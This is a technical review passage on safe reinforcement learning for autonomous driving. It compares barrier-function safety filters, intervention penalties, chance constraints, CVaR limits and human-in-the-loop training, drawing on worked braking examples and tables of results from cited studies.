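Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², but the filter makes the car brake at 3.2 m/s². The next state and the reward both result from the braking, so it seems natural to record the braking as the action.

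Recording the executed action suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another controller chose. On-policy algorithms assume that every recorded action came from the current policy. Suppose the policy draws its accelerations from a bell curve centred on 1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², but the executed action is −3.2 m/s². The curve is almost 7,000 times lower there than at its centre, and an update that treats the action as the policy's own choice can go badly wrong. In the drone benchmark, recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, which usually changes the action more. The harm was most noticeable with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm.

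Xu and colleagues use a version of PPO and record the proposed action. The filter then counts as part of the environment, as if the policy had pressed the accelerator and the car had responded by braking. This is consistent, but proposals of 1, 0 and −2 m/s² all lead to braking at 3.2 m/s², and so to the same next state and reward. Because a learner improves by comparing the results of different actions, the gradient here is flat, and the policy may go on proposing acceleration indefinitely.

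An intervention penalty restores the slope. Xu and colleagues subtract the following amount from the reward at each step:

ζ·Δt·( |a − a_nom|/v_max + |ω − ω_nom|/φ_max )

Here a and ω are the acceleration and steering rate that the car carries out, and a_nom and ω_nom are those the policy proposed. The time step Δt is 0.1 seconds, v_max is the speed limit, φ_max is the largest steering angle, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages the policy to propose actions that the filter would accept. With the paper's values of ζ = 3 and a limit of 50 km/h, the three proposals above receive penalties of 0.09, 0.07 and 0.03, while a proposal of −3.2 m/s² receives none.

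In the drone benchmark, with both replacement and projection, even a constant penalty for each intervention produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that a policy may learn to avoid the penalty without becoming safer.

### When the filter comes off

Wang's experiment shows how much a policy can come to depend on the filter. On motorway scenes held back from training, the policies trained with the filter had no accidents while it was running. When Wang switched it off, the one trained without a penalty collided in 29.3% of scenes and left the road in another 18.9%. A policy trained without a filter collided in only 3.1%. The filter had prevented the first policy from experiencing the consequences of dangerous actions during training.

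With a penalty in training, the collision rate without the filter was 4.3%, close to that of the ordinary policy but no better. The penalty also helped filtered policies reach their goal more often. In a second simulator, where other vehicles react, they reached it in 82% of trips with the penalty and 69% without it, compared with 88% for the unfiltered policy.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a humanoid robot with a filter, then remove it because the robot's limited computing power and noisy sensors make a run-time filter impractical. During training, the filter corrects each action, and a barrier-based reward penalises both the violation and the size of the correction. The filter has a single linear constraint, so a short formula replaces the solver and thousands of simulations can run at once.

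To separate the effects of the two parts, the team used a simple task in which a disc must reach a goal without touching walls or obstacles. The table gives the success rates across 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier-based reward | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

As on Wang's motorway, training with the filter alone produced a policy that, when run without the filter, performed worse than one trained with neither the filter nor the reward. The reward accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since the gap between 91.9% and 92.7% is small enough to be chance. The filter mainly prevented violations during training. It may also have made the policy more robust, because when the disc's motion was randomly disturbed, the success rate without a run-time filter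 was 91.7% after training with both the filter and the reward, compared with 87.6% after training with the reward alone. Even so, removing the run-time filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The case for removing the filter is weaker for a car, because the Backup-Horizon filter needs only about 13 milliseconds per decision. The disc can also change its velocity instantly, so it has no stopping distance and a barrier that looks one step ahead is enough, whereas a car's barrier must look further ahead.

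### Learning the vehicle model at the same time

A filter that runs during training on a real vehicle needs a model of that vehicle, and the first version may be poor. Cheng and colleagues proposed a way to improve it as training goes on. They describe their algorithm as the first to combine barrier-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning. The next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ) + g(sₜ)·aₜ + d(sₜ)

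where f and g are the rough model and d is its unknown error. After each step, subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state gives one measurement of d. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical method for fitting an unknown function, turns these measurements into an estimate of the error at every state, along with a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near states the car has already visited and large elsewhere.

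The filter then requires

ĥ − k·σ ≥ (1 − η)·h

where h is the present safety margin, ĥ is the margin predicted for the next step, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and η is the fraction of the margin that one step may use up. The factor k sets the level of confidence, and a value of 2 gives about 95%. Suppose the present margin is 5 metres and η is 0.5, so that at least 2.5 metres must remain. An action with a predicted margin of 3 metres fails while σ is 0.4 metres, because 3 − 0.8 is only 2.2. Once further driving has reduced σ to 0.1 metres, the same action passes with 2.8. The filter thus starts out cautious and relaxes as the data accumulate.

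Cheng and colleagues refit the Gaussian process between rounds of training, using only the latest 1,000 or so measurements because computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In simulations of a pendulum and of a car following other cars, the method stayed safe throughout training and learned faster than the algorithms they compared it with.

The guarantee is probabilistic and requires the confidence interval to hold at every state along the way, which is a stronger condition than 95% confidence at each state separately. The error term d(s) is also limited because it depends on the state but not on the action. It cannot represent an error that grows with the command, as happens when wet brakes deliver only half the deceleration that the filter commands. Wang also points out that the car-following test had a single safety constraint and assumed that the other vehicles'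 accelerations were known, apart from some noise.

### Barrier conditions as rewards

A reward can use the barrier condition without a filter running. Xu and Alrifaee tested such a reward at a simulated intersection of small connected cars. They compared it with two common penalties, one for being close to another car and one for a short time to collision (the time until two cars would meet if both held their velocity). They scored each minute of traffic by adding one point for every car that reached its exit and subtracting one for every collision, with a small deduction for rough driving.

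Averaged over all the settings tested, the barrier-based reward scored 7.2, the time-to-collision penalty −2.3 and the distance penalty −2.8. With the best setting for each, they scored 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, respectively. The barrier-based reward's main advantage over the time-to-collision penalty was therefore that it worked without careful tuning.

That reward accounts for only the next moment. Xu and colleagues tried a similar one-step reward on their roundabout and intersection, and it hardly helped. Without a filter, the trained policies collided 0.71 times per kilometre on the familiar map and 1.61 times on the unfamiliar one, compared with 0.86 and 1.27 for the time-to-collision penalty. A reward based on the Backup-Horizon condition reduced these rates to 0.05 and 0.59.

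The braking example shows where the difference comes from. At 10 m/s with 10 metres left before the 2-metre line, a car that holds its speed still satisfies the one-step condition, so the one-step reward gives no penalty. But its margin after full braking would shrink from 1.16 metres to 0.16, and the Backup-Horizon condition, with the setting used for the reward, allows it to fall only to 0.93. The 0.77-metre shortfall brings a penalty of 0.28 out of a maximum of 1, while the car can still stop. Policies trained with the Backup-Horizon reward drove more slowly during training, at 38–40% of the speed limit compared with 47–51% for the others, but in later tests about as many cars reached their exits.

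A reward of this kind cannot guarantee safety, because the policy can accept more danger in exchange for more progress. In Xu and Alrifaee's formula, a car at full speed gets up to 0.1 per step for moving forward. The penalty for endangering another car is averaged over all the other cars, then averaged again with the terms for the two road edges. With eight other cars at the intersection, the worst possible violation against one of them reduces the reward by 1/24, or about 0.04, so cutting in can increase the total reward. The Backup-Horizon reward avoids this problem by using the worst violation instead of the average. In both formulas, however, each penalty is capped, so once an action reaches the cap, a more dangerous one is not penalized more.

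### Fine-tuning with the filter running

Xu and colleagues then tested whether an unsafe policy can improve without crashing. They fine-tuned the ten unsafe policies from their filter tests separately on each of the two maps, giving 20 runs per method. When a filter was running, the policy also received the intervention penalty. Before fine-tuning, the policies collided 0.89 times per kilometre without a filter.

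| Method | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, Backup-Horizon reward | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| One-step filter, exact distance between convex shapes | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Backup barrier, fixed horizon | 0 | 0.07 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-Horizon filter | 0 | 0.04 |

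The Backup-Horizon reward and the Backup-Horizon filter produced equally safe policies, but the reward led to many crashes during training. Each run simulated 5.7 hours of traffic with 12 or 16 cars. At an average of 20 km/h, the cars drove about 1,600 kilometres, and they had about 1,500 collisions.

Fine-tuning with the Backup-Horizon filter made the policies safer without making the cars stand still. After fine-tuning, 1.02 cars per second reached their exits when the policies ran without the filter, up from 0.86. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of actions, down from 13.7%, and emergency fallbacks were about 13 times rarer. Most of the fall in collisions came in the first 40 of the 100 training rounds.

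Shielding, a replacement method, did as well as the Backup-Horizon filter, a projection method. The choice between them mattered on the drone but made no visible difference to the final policy here. The fixed-horizon barrier lost its guarantee at some point in 19 of its 20 runs, although no collision followed.

A rate of 0.04 is one collision every 25 kilometres, so the filter has to stay on after training. Each fine-tuned policy was tested only on the map it was fine-tuned on, and the collisions might return on a third map. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues do not learn corrections to the filter's vehicle model, so a real car with slow brakes could still crash while it learned.

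### A human hand on the wheel

A person can replace the filter. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had someone watch the policy drive in the MetaDrive simulator and take over with a steering wheel when danger approached. This method needs no barrier function, vehicle model or reward from the simulator.

The method, called HACO, learns from the takeovers in two ways. At each one, it raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the policy's, and ordinary value learning carries these estimates back to earlier moments. It also charges the policy an intervention cost at the first step of the takeover:

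C = 1 − (a·a_h)/(‖a‖·‖a_h‖)

Here a is the policy's action and a_h is the human's. Each is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. The fraction measures how closely the two actions point in the same direction. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes, the cost is 2. If the policy brakes gently and the human brakes hard, the cost is 0, so the policy can learn to brake harder only from the value estimates.

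Both parts of the design mattered. Without an intervention cost, the policy learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, which forced the human to take over and supply good actions. With a constant cost of 1 per takeover, the policy learned not to move. People react late, so a constant cost often penalizes the policy for an action that was already correcting the mistake.

The table compares HACO with standard algorithms in traffic with scattered obstacles. SAC is an off-policy algorithm, and every collision counts as one violation.

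| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per 1,000 steps | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 51% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 4.4 | 21% |
| SAC with crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% |
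| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |

Li, Peng and Zhou emphasise that HACO had about a hundredth as many violations as the other methods. Much of the difference arises because HACO needed so little training. Per step, HACO had a little over half as many violations as the best standard algorithm, although that algorithm's average includes the later part of its training, when it presumably crashed less.

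The policy committed thirty violations in about 50 minutes, or roughly one every 100 seconds, even with a person watching throughout and driving 28% of the time. That rate would be intolerable on a street. The finished policy still averaged 0.79 violations per trip, compared with 0.16 for the human expert, and it drove timidly because the humans had mostly intervened by slowing down. Each experiment had only one participant, and the team repeated the main experiment just three times.

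Later work keeps the same arrangement. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) also uses real people in MetaDrive, with a gamepad, keyboard or steering wheel, and measures the danger to the person supervising by counting training crashes. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) continues the work on learning from takeovers.

Li, Peng and Zhou chose a simulator because of the risk to their participants, and learning on real vehicles remains rare. Of the 18 driving studies in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, only two included physical experiments, one of them with a small model race car. *Learning to Drive in a Day*, which Alex Kendall and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known case of learning on a full-size car. A safety driver took over whenever the car went wrong, and the reward was the distance the car had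 covered before the takeover. The car learned to follow a lane within a handful of episodes, but that task does not require judging gaps in traffic or giving way to pedestrians.

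## Barriers, chance constraints and risk limits compared and combined

The braking example assumed an exact measurement of the distance to the obstacle, but real sensors have some error. A plain barrier filter doesn't account for this error, but a filter can also require the barrier condition to hold with a set probability (a chance constraint) or on average over the worst cases (a CVaR limit). Both then apply to a single decision, which makes them easy to compare with the barrier.

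### One obstacle and three amounts of braking

The car is again travelling at 10 m/s and must stop at least 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle. It measures the distance as 15 metres, but the true distance follows a bell curve around this value with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The margin left after full braking, h, therefore averages 4.67 metres, also with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With α = 1, the barrier condition at this speed is

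u ≤ −6 + 0.6·h

A plain filter uses the average, 4.67, and requires the car to brake at 3.2 m/s² or more. If the car brakes at exactly 3.2 m/s², the true condition holds only when the obstacle is at least as far away as measured, which is half the time.

A chance constraint with δ = 0.001 requires the condition to hold with at least 99.9% probability. In a normal distribution, 99.9% of outcomes lie above a point 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. The filter therefore uses 4.67 − 3.09 = 1.58 and requires about 5.1 m/s².

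A CVaR limit at the same level uses the average of h over the worst 0.1% of cases. That average is 3.37 standard deviations below the overall average, so the filter uses 1.30 for h and requires about 5.2 m/s².

Breaking the condition is much less serious than a collision. The car would already be unable to stop before the 2-metre line only if the obstacle were more than 4.67 metres closer than measured, which has a probability of about 1.5 in a million. The extra braking matters more later in the approach. If the policy never brakes and the measurement error stays constant, the plain filter lets the car creep up to the measured 2-metre line, so it crosses the true line in half of all approaches and touches the obstacle in 2.3%. With the chance constraint, the car stops 3.09 metres earlier and crosses the true line in 0.1%.

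Both stricter filters stop working when the error grows, because they require more than the 6 m/s² that the brakes can supply. This happens above a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres for the chance constraint and about 1.4 metres for CVaR.

### When the chance constraint and CVaR part

The two results are close because the tail of a bell curve thins out so quickly that cases beyond the 0.1% point are seldom far beyond it. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends tail measures such as CVaR for distributions that are lopsided or have heavy tails or several peaks.

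Sensors can easily produce such a distribution, for example when the obstacle is a parked lorry and the sensor occasionally misses a load sticking out behind it. The table shows the braking, in m/s², that each filter would require in this case.

| Error in the measured distance | Plain barrier | Chance constraint, 0.1% | CVaR, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve only | 3.2 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Plus a missed 5-metre load in 1 case in 2,000 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
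| Plus a missed 10-metre load in 1 case in 2,000 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Plus a missed 10-metre load in 1 case in 500 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

As in the pedestrian example, only CVaR accounts for the size of a danger whose probability is within the permitted 0.1%. At one case in 500, the load's probability exceeds that limit, and the chance constraint jumps to almost the same value as CVaR.

The brakes cannot deliver any of the values above 6. If a 10-metre load is there, the car needs to have slowed down much earlier, and a CVaR filter that accounted for such loads would have made it do so.

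Predictions of other people's movements often have several peaks too. *DiffCVaR* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a CVaR barrier for a robot among moving obstacles. It represents each obstacle's future motion as a mixture of bell curves, one for each likely movement, so a pedestrian who will probably keep walking but may turn into the road would have at least two. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that a CVaR barrier depends only on the average outcome at a risk level of 1, and only on the worst outcome as the level approaches 0.

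### A barrier that holds with a set probability

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, put the chance constraint directly into the barrier condition:

P[ h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(xₖ) ] ≥ 1 − δ

Each step may use up at most a fraction κ of the margin, as in the ordinary discrete condition, but this limit now has to hold only with probability 1 − δ. The filter needs some information about the errors to enforce it.

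If the error is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, the calculation is as simple as in the braking example. The filter subtracts a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean and treats the result as certain. If the error doesn't depend on the control, the constraint stays linear and the filter still solves a quadratic program.

Knowing only the average and the variance is far less useful. A general result called Cantelli's inequality then requires a margin of

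√((1 − δ)/δ)

standard deviations, which is 31.6 for δ = 0.001. In the braking example, the filter would demand more than 22 m/s². The brakes could satisfy it only for a δ of 4.4% or more. Most of this cost comes from allowing for strange distributions that a real sensor may never produce, but the filter has no way to rule them out.

CVaR has the same difficulty. *A Risk-Aware Control* (Kishida, 2023) uses worst-case CVaR, the highest tail risk among the distributions under consideration. When only the average and variance of the error are known, this measure also requires a margin of 31.6 standard deviations for a single condition that is linear in the error. A safe set with flat boundaries leads to a quadratic program, while an ellipsoidal set requires a semidefinite program, which generally takes longer to solve.

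A third option is to record N errors and choose a control that satisfies the condition for all of them. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Mestres and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples, which for a one-dimensional error is

N ≥ (2/δ)·(ln(1/β) + 1)

where β is the permitted probability that the sample is misleading. For δ = 0.001 and 99% confidence, N is about 11,200. If the errors really follow the bell curve, the worst of these samples will typically make the filter brake at about 5.5 m/s². That is a modest increase over 5.1 for not having to know the curve, provided that the recorded errors resemble those the car will meet.

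### Merging with human drivers

Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2021), in *Probabilistic Safety-Assured Adaptive Merging Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a probabilistic barrier for a car on a motorway as other vehicles joined from a ramp. Their barrier is the squared distance between two vehicles minus the square of the required distance, 8 metres. They model the other driver as keeping a steady speed apart from random variations that follow a known normal distribution. The filter must satisfy the barrier condition with 99% probability at each moment.

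In 400 simulated trials with one merging vehicle and random starting positions and speeds, the cars always stayed at least 8 metres apart. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The trials involved no learning, since an ordinary planner supplied the nominal acceleration.

The filter also adjusts α, the parameter that limits how fast the margin may shrink. When no available acceleration satisfies the condition at the designer's preferred α, the filter raises α until one does. In one test, a filter with a fixed α found no solution for more than 100 time steps and let the cars get too close, while the filter with an adjustable α kept them far enough apart.

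Raising α keeps the program solvable, but it doesn't always keep the car safe. Lyu and colleagues use an α of 15 for aggressive driving. With that value, this type of barrier and a 2-metre clearance, the car in the braking example could hold 10 m/s until about 0.8 metres before the line. The filter could then raise α until full braking satisfied the condition, but the car needs 8.3 metres to stop. An adjustable α therefore doesn't provide the kind of recursive feasibility that a backup manoeuvre does.

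*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (2022) added a policy trained to drive efficiently, whose actions the probabilistic barrier corrects, again with a probability of 99% and a gap of 8 metres. The tests used the CARLA simulator and recordings of traffic on Interstate 80 in the United States. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Safe Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (2023), Udatha, Lyu and Dolan added two more sets of recordings, US-101 and exiD, and tested the effect of removing parts of the system. They argue that the barrier also makes the reward easier to design, because the reward no longer has to prevent every collision.

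The 2022 results show the distance between the vehicles over time but give no collision rates, so they are hard to compare with results from other methods. Recorded drivers also cannot respond to the car, although merging depends largely on whether the other driver makes room. These experiments, none of which involved an urban junction, show that the combination can run with a learned policy, but they are weak evidence about how often it fails.

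### How a small risk per step adds up

A probabilistic barrier limits the risk at each step, but passengers care about the whole trip. If the condition holds with probability 1 − δ at every step, whatever happened before, then Mestres and colleagues can guarantee safety over H steps only with a probability of

(1 − δ)ᴴ

If the chance of violating the constraint is limited to δ = 0.1% at each 0.1-second step, the guaranteed probability of satisfying it throughout ten seconds is 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90.5%, so the risk can reach about 9.5%. At the 99% level used in the merging experiments, the guaranteed probability over the same 100 steps would be 37%.

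The real risk may be much lower, because failures at different steps often happen on the same trips. The car may also violate the barrier condition and still have some margin left. The formula gives a guarantee for the worst case it covers, so a filter can do far better in tests than its guarantee implies.

Mestres and colleagues tested a probabilistic safety filter in a simulated corridor, with δ, the allowed chance of a violation at each step, set to 10%. Over 20 steps, this guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe, but far fewer of the 400 trajectories were unsafe than the permitted 88%. They also tested the filter on a four-legged robot crossing a slippery, sloping ramp. The robot consistently left the safe area both without a filter and with a barrier filter that ignored disturbances, but it stayed inside in four of five runs with the probabilistic filter.

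One remedy is to make each step stricter. To keep the total risk over ten seconds to 0.1%, δ must be about 0.001%. In the braking example, this raises the required braking from 5.1 to 5.8 m/s². That increase is manageable, but the filter now relies on the bell curve being accurate for errors that occur once in 100,000 cases, which few developers will have enough data to check.

Limiting the probability of a violation at each step to a fixed δ above zero does not ensure safety over unlimited driving, so *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) calculates the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

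*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) proposes a different remedy, applying the barrier idea to the probability of staying safe over a long period instead of to the distance from an obstacle. The controller still decides one step at a time, but it chooses actions that keep this probability from falling, so the condition accounts for accumulated risk. However, the controller needs an accurate estimate of the probability in every state, and in traffic this depends on what other road users will do.

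### What each formulation limits

The table compares the main formulations. The running times come from different computers and tests, so only large differences between them mean anything.

| Formulation | What it limits or guarantees | Horizon | Model it needs | Protection during training | Added run-time cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | Nothing fixed; crashes cost reward | Whole trip | None | No | None | The car accepts crashes that save enough time |
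| Average-cost limit | Average cost over many trips | Whole trip | None | No | None | A few trips have a very high cost |
| Chance constraint in training | Share of trips with a violation | Trip or fixed window | None, or a differentiable motion model | No | None | Violations exceed δ, or add up over many windows |
| Risk budget in a planner | Probability of any failure in a plan | One plan | Probabilities of other drivers' actions | Planner need not learn | Up to several seconds for an exact solution | Every new plan brings a new budget |
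| CVaR in training | Raises the worst returns, with no fixed limit | Whole trip | None | No | None | Very rare accidents have no effect, or the car freezes |
| One-step barrier filter | Margin stays non-negative | Every step, while a solution exists | Car and other road users | Yes, while a solution exists | 5–16 ms | No permitted control is left |
| Probabilistic or CVaR barrier | Condition holds with a set probability, or on average in the worst cases | One step | As above, plus the errors | Partly | About 4–80 ms | Risk adds up, or large errors leave no solution |
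| Filter with a backup manoeuvre | Margin stays non-negative and a way to stop always exists | Every step | Everyone's motion until the cars stop | Yes, if the model holds | 3–28 ms | The car brakes needlessly, or someone breaks the assumptions |

The times for probabilistic barriers come from the corridor simulation by Mestres and colleagues. Three versions took less than 4 milliseconds per decision, while the one that checked every recorded error took 80. Here too, the versions with fewer violations generally stopped having a feasible solution at smaller disturbances.

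The training methods add no computation at run time, but they leave the policy's actions unchecked. A filter checks whether each action is safe, but it doesn't identify which of two safe actions will get the car across the junction. These limitations are the main argument for combining the training methods with a filter.

### Letting uncertainty decide how strict the barrier is

The simplest combination trains a policy and then applies a fixed barrier function to its actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* shows how this can fail. Its policy used several critics to learn from the worst returns and drove through a simulated four-way intersection with ten other vehicles. Each version completed 200 left turns, 200 straight crossings and 200 right turns.

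Without a barrier, the policy collided in 10.5% of trips and froze (took more than 20 seconds) in 1.2%. A fixed truncated Taylor barrier reduced collisions to 2.8% but increased freezing to 27.8%. The car froze in 48% of straight crossings.

The solution uses a vote among the critics. At each step, the filter calculates a corrected action, and every critic compares it with the policy's own action. The car follows the policy if the share of critics that rate its action higher is greater than the percentile of the current uncertainty. With five critics, the policy needs three votes when uncertainty is at its median, one when uncertainty is among the lowest 20%, and all five when it is at the 95th percentile.

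With voting, the car froze in only 4.7% of trips and collided in 3.7%. The difference between 3.7% and 2.8% is about five collisions in 600 trips, which could easily be chance. But the barrier is now barely binding, because a unanimous vote can overrule it at almost any level of uncertainty. By the paper's own account, the barrier also covers only a single step and ignores changes in the obstacles' motion.

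In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the vote with an adjustable barrier but kept the five critics and the training on the worst quarter of returns. They calculated uncertainty from the critics' disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of their five CVaR estimates, and the spread of outcomes within the worst quarter of each critic's predictions. The total uncertainty σ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two values.

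The filter then requires

Δh + ŵ + s(σ) + λ·h ≥ 0

Here Δh is the predicted change in the margin, λ is the fraction of the margin that one step may use up, and ŵ is the correction from a network that predicts the model's errors. The new term is the slack s(σ). A positive slack makes the condition easier to satisfy, and a negative one makes it stricter:

s(σ) = η·(σ₉₅ − σ), for σ below σ₉₇.₅

The constant η sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ₉₅ and σ₉₇.₅ are the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the uncertainty. Above σ₉₇.₅, the slack falls twice as fast. The team tested the adjustment with the truncated Taylor barrier and the exponential barrier, which is a high-order barrier with constant rates.

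### What the tests at the intersection show

Li and colleagues compared their system with several other learning methods on the mixed trips and dense left turns described earlier. Two of these methods correct actions in simple ways. Linear projection predicts an action's cost with a straight-line approximation and moves the action until the predicted cost is low enough. Gradient correction adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps, using a learned cost estimate. A third method, Recovery RL, switches to a separate cautious policy when the estimated risk of a future violation exceeds a threshold.

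The table includes the versions that omit parts of the system. As before, violations include breaches of traffic rules.

| Method | Violations, mixed trips | Frozen, mixed trips | Violations, dense left turn | Frozen, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learning | 21.1% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier on average cost | 12.4% | 13.1% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| Linear projection | 22.5% | 0.2% | 36.1% | 0.6% |
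| Recovery RL | 15.0% | 42.0% | 15.8% | 47.3% |
| Gradient correction | 11.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| CVaR training, no barrier | 10.1% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed exponential barrier | 8.7% | 82.4% | 7.6% | 83.5% |
| Fixed Taylor barrier | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| CVaR training, adjustable exponential barrier | 5.8% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| CVaR training, adjustable Taylor barrier | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

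The version with the adjustable Taylor barrier had the fewest violations on mixed trips. It completed 92.3% of those trips and 86.3% of dense left turns, compared with 88.5% and 81.6% for gradient correction, the best competing method. This difference in completion is fairly small, and for dense left turns it is within the variation between training runs. The advantage in violations is clearer, but the car also drove more slowly, averaging 7.3 m/s on mixed trips compared with 8.7 m/s under gradient correction.

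Linear projection evidently didn't help. It did slightly worse than no constraint, but its results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so the difference between 22.5% and 21.1% is too small to be meaningful. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to the straight-line approximation of the cost.

All these results come from three training runs per method in one simulator, where the other cars follow a standard driver model and yield when a collision is likely. The average decision took 22 milliseconds and the slowest took less than 60, which is fast enough for ten decisions per second. The barrier accounted for about 44% of the average decision time.

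### Which part did the work

In the dense left turn, using five distributional critics and training on the worst quarter of returns reduced violations from 35.3% to 15.5%. Adding the adjustable barrier reduced them to 7.9%. Nearly three-quarters of the total reduction therefore came from the training changes and the rest from the barrier, whose share was about a third on mixed trips.

The barrier still has a large effect. It removed about half of the remaining violations but raised the share of frozen trips by three to five percentage points.

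The fixed barriers were less safe than the adjustable one per completed trip, although they seem almost as safe or even safer if completion is ignored. With the fixed Taylor barrier, the car completed only 9.2% of mixed trips, and there was one violation for every two completed trips, compared with one for every twenty with the adjustable barrier. In the dense left turn, there was one violation for every two or three completed trips with the fixed barrier and one for every eleven with the adjustable barrier.

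Li and colleagues attribute the freezing to rigid safety margins and their effect on learning, since a car that hardly moves seldom experiences the situations it needs to learn from. The 2025 results support this explanation. A fixed barrier that filtered an already trained policy made it freeze in 27.8% of trips, whereas the later policies trained with a fixed barrier froze in more than 80%. The settings were not identical, but the contrast suggests that a strict filter can do more harm during training than afterwards.

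The Backup-Horizon filter, by contrast, allowed policies to improve during fine-tuning without making the cars stand still. Two differences are that those policies could already drive and that their filter used the car's actual stopping distance.

The barriers of Li and colleagues use only the squared distance between vehicles, so they can be much stricter than necessary, given how hard the car can brake. With the published rates of 1.5 and 0.3 and a 2-metre clearance, the exponential barrier without slack would require braking at 8.0 m/s² in the braking example, although 6 m/s² would stop the car in time. Loosening such a barrier may let the car use gaps that were already safe. A less conservative barrier might have done the same without any measure of uncertainty, but the study doesn't test one.

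### Does the combined system guarantee safety?

Li and colleagues write that their adjustable barrier reduces excessive caution "while maintaining safety guarantees". This doesn't follow from the condition they use.

An ordinary discrete barrier prevents the margin from becoming negative because it does not allow a margin of zero to shrink. If ŵ is zero and the barrier has a constant slack s, a margin of zero can fall to −s at the next step and keep falling as far as −s/λ. Suppose two cars must keep their centres at least 5 metres apart, so that the margin h is the squared distance minus 25. With λ = 0.1 and a slack of 0.2, h can fall to −2 and the distance to about 4.8 metres.

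Losing 20 centimetres may be harmless if the required distance includes a larger buffer. A designer could try to prove that the slack never uses up the buffer, which would require a limit on the slack and a permitted control at every step. The proof would replace the original guarantee with one for a slightly larger set.

The slack is also positive whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, so in ordinary driving the filter loosens the condition most of the time, unless the correction ŵ cancels the slack.

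A deeper problem is that the critics' confidence is not directly tied to the physics of stopping. All five may rate a gap as safe because their training included no example of a driver accelerating into it. The filter would then relax just when a barrier is most useful. In one of the paper's examples, three crashed cars blocked the junction. Uncertainty rose sharply, the filter tightened, and the car slowed and steered around them. This one successful trip illustrates the intended behaviour but is little evidence of how often the mechanism detects danger.

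The guarantee also fails for reasons other than slack. Even the fixed barriers had violation rates between 3.4% and 8.7%, though some of these may have been violations of traffic rules that the barrier was not meant to enforce. The model also assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, which the simulated drivers did not always do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that limits on braking and steering can leave the filter without a permitted control, and forward invariance then no longer holds.

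The system doesn't make exploration safe either. Early in training, the versions with an adjustable barrier had more violations than those with a fixed one. The team considers this useful because the policy can experiment near the boundary and learn from its mistakes. That is reasonable in a simulator, but it rules out training the same way on a street.

### The missing competitor

None of the methods compared was a chance-constrained learner. Recovery RL comes closest because it estimates the probability of a future violation, but it uses this estimate to decide when to switch policies and sets no limit on the share of trips that fail.

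This gap is significant because a joint chance constraint limits the violation rate reported in the table. A learner with δ set to 5% would have been a natural comparison for the system's 4.5% rate. Violations at this level are frequent enough to estimate fairly precisely, since 1,000 trips per estimate would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

The car-following test Peng and colleagues published in 2020 does include such a learner and a safety filter. The learner came closer than the filter to both safety targets and earned more reward. This result favours the chance constraint, but the task was much easier, with one car ahead in a single lane and a motion model the learner could use. The test included neither CVaR training nor a filter with a backup manoeuvre, so it cannot show which of the three approaches would do best in a left turn across dense traffic.

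## Whether the constraints hold on real roads

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators, where the safety filter usually receives every road user's exact position and the brakes respond at once. Neither is certain on a real road. Researchers have tried a few safety filters on physical vehicles, mostly on closed tracks, and at least one robotaxi company says it checks every trajectory its cars plan.

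### How a guarantee fails outside the simulator

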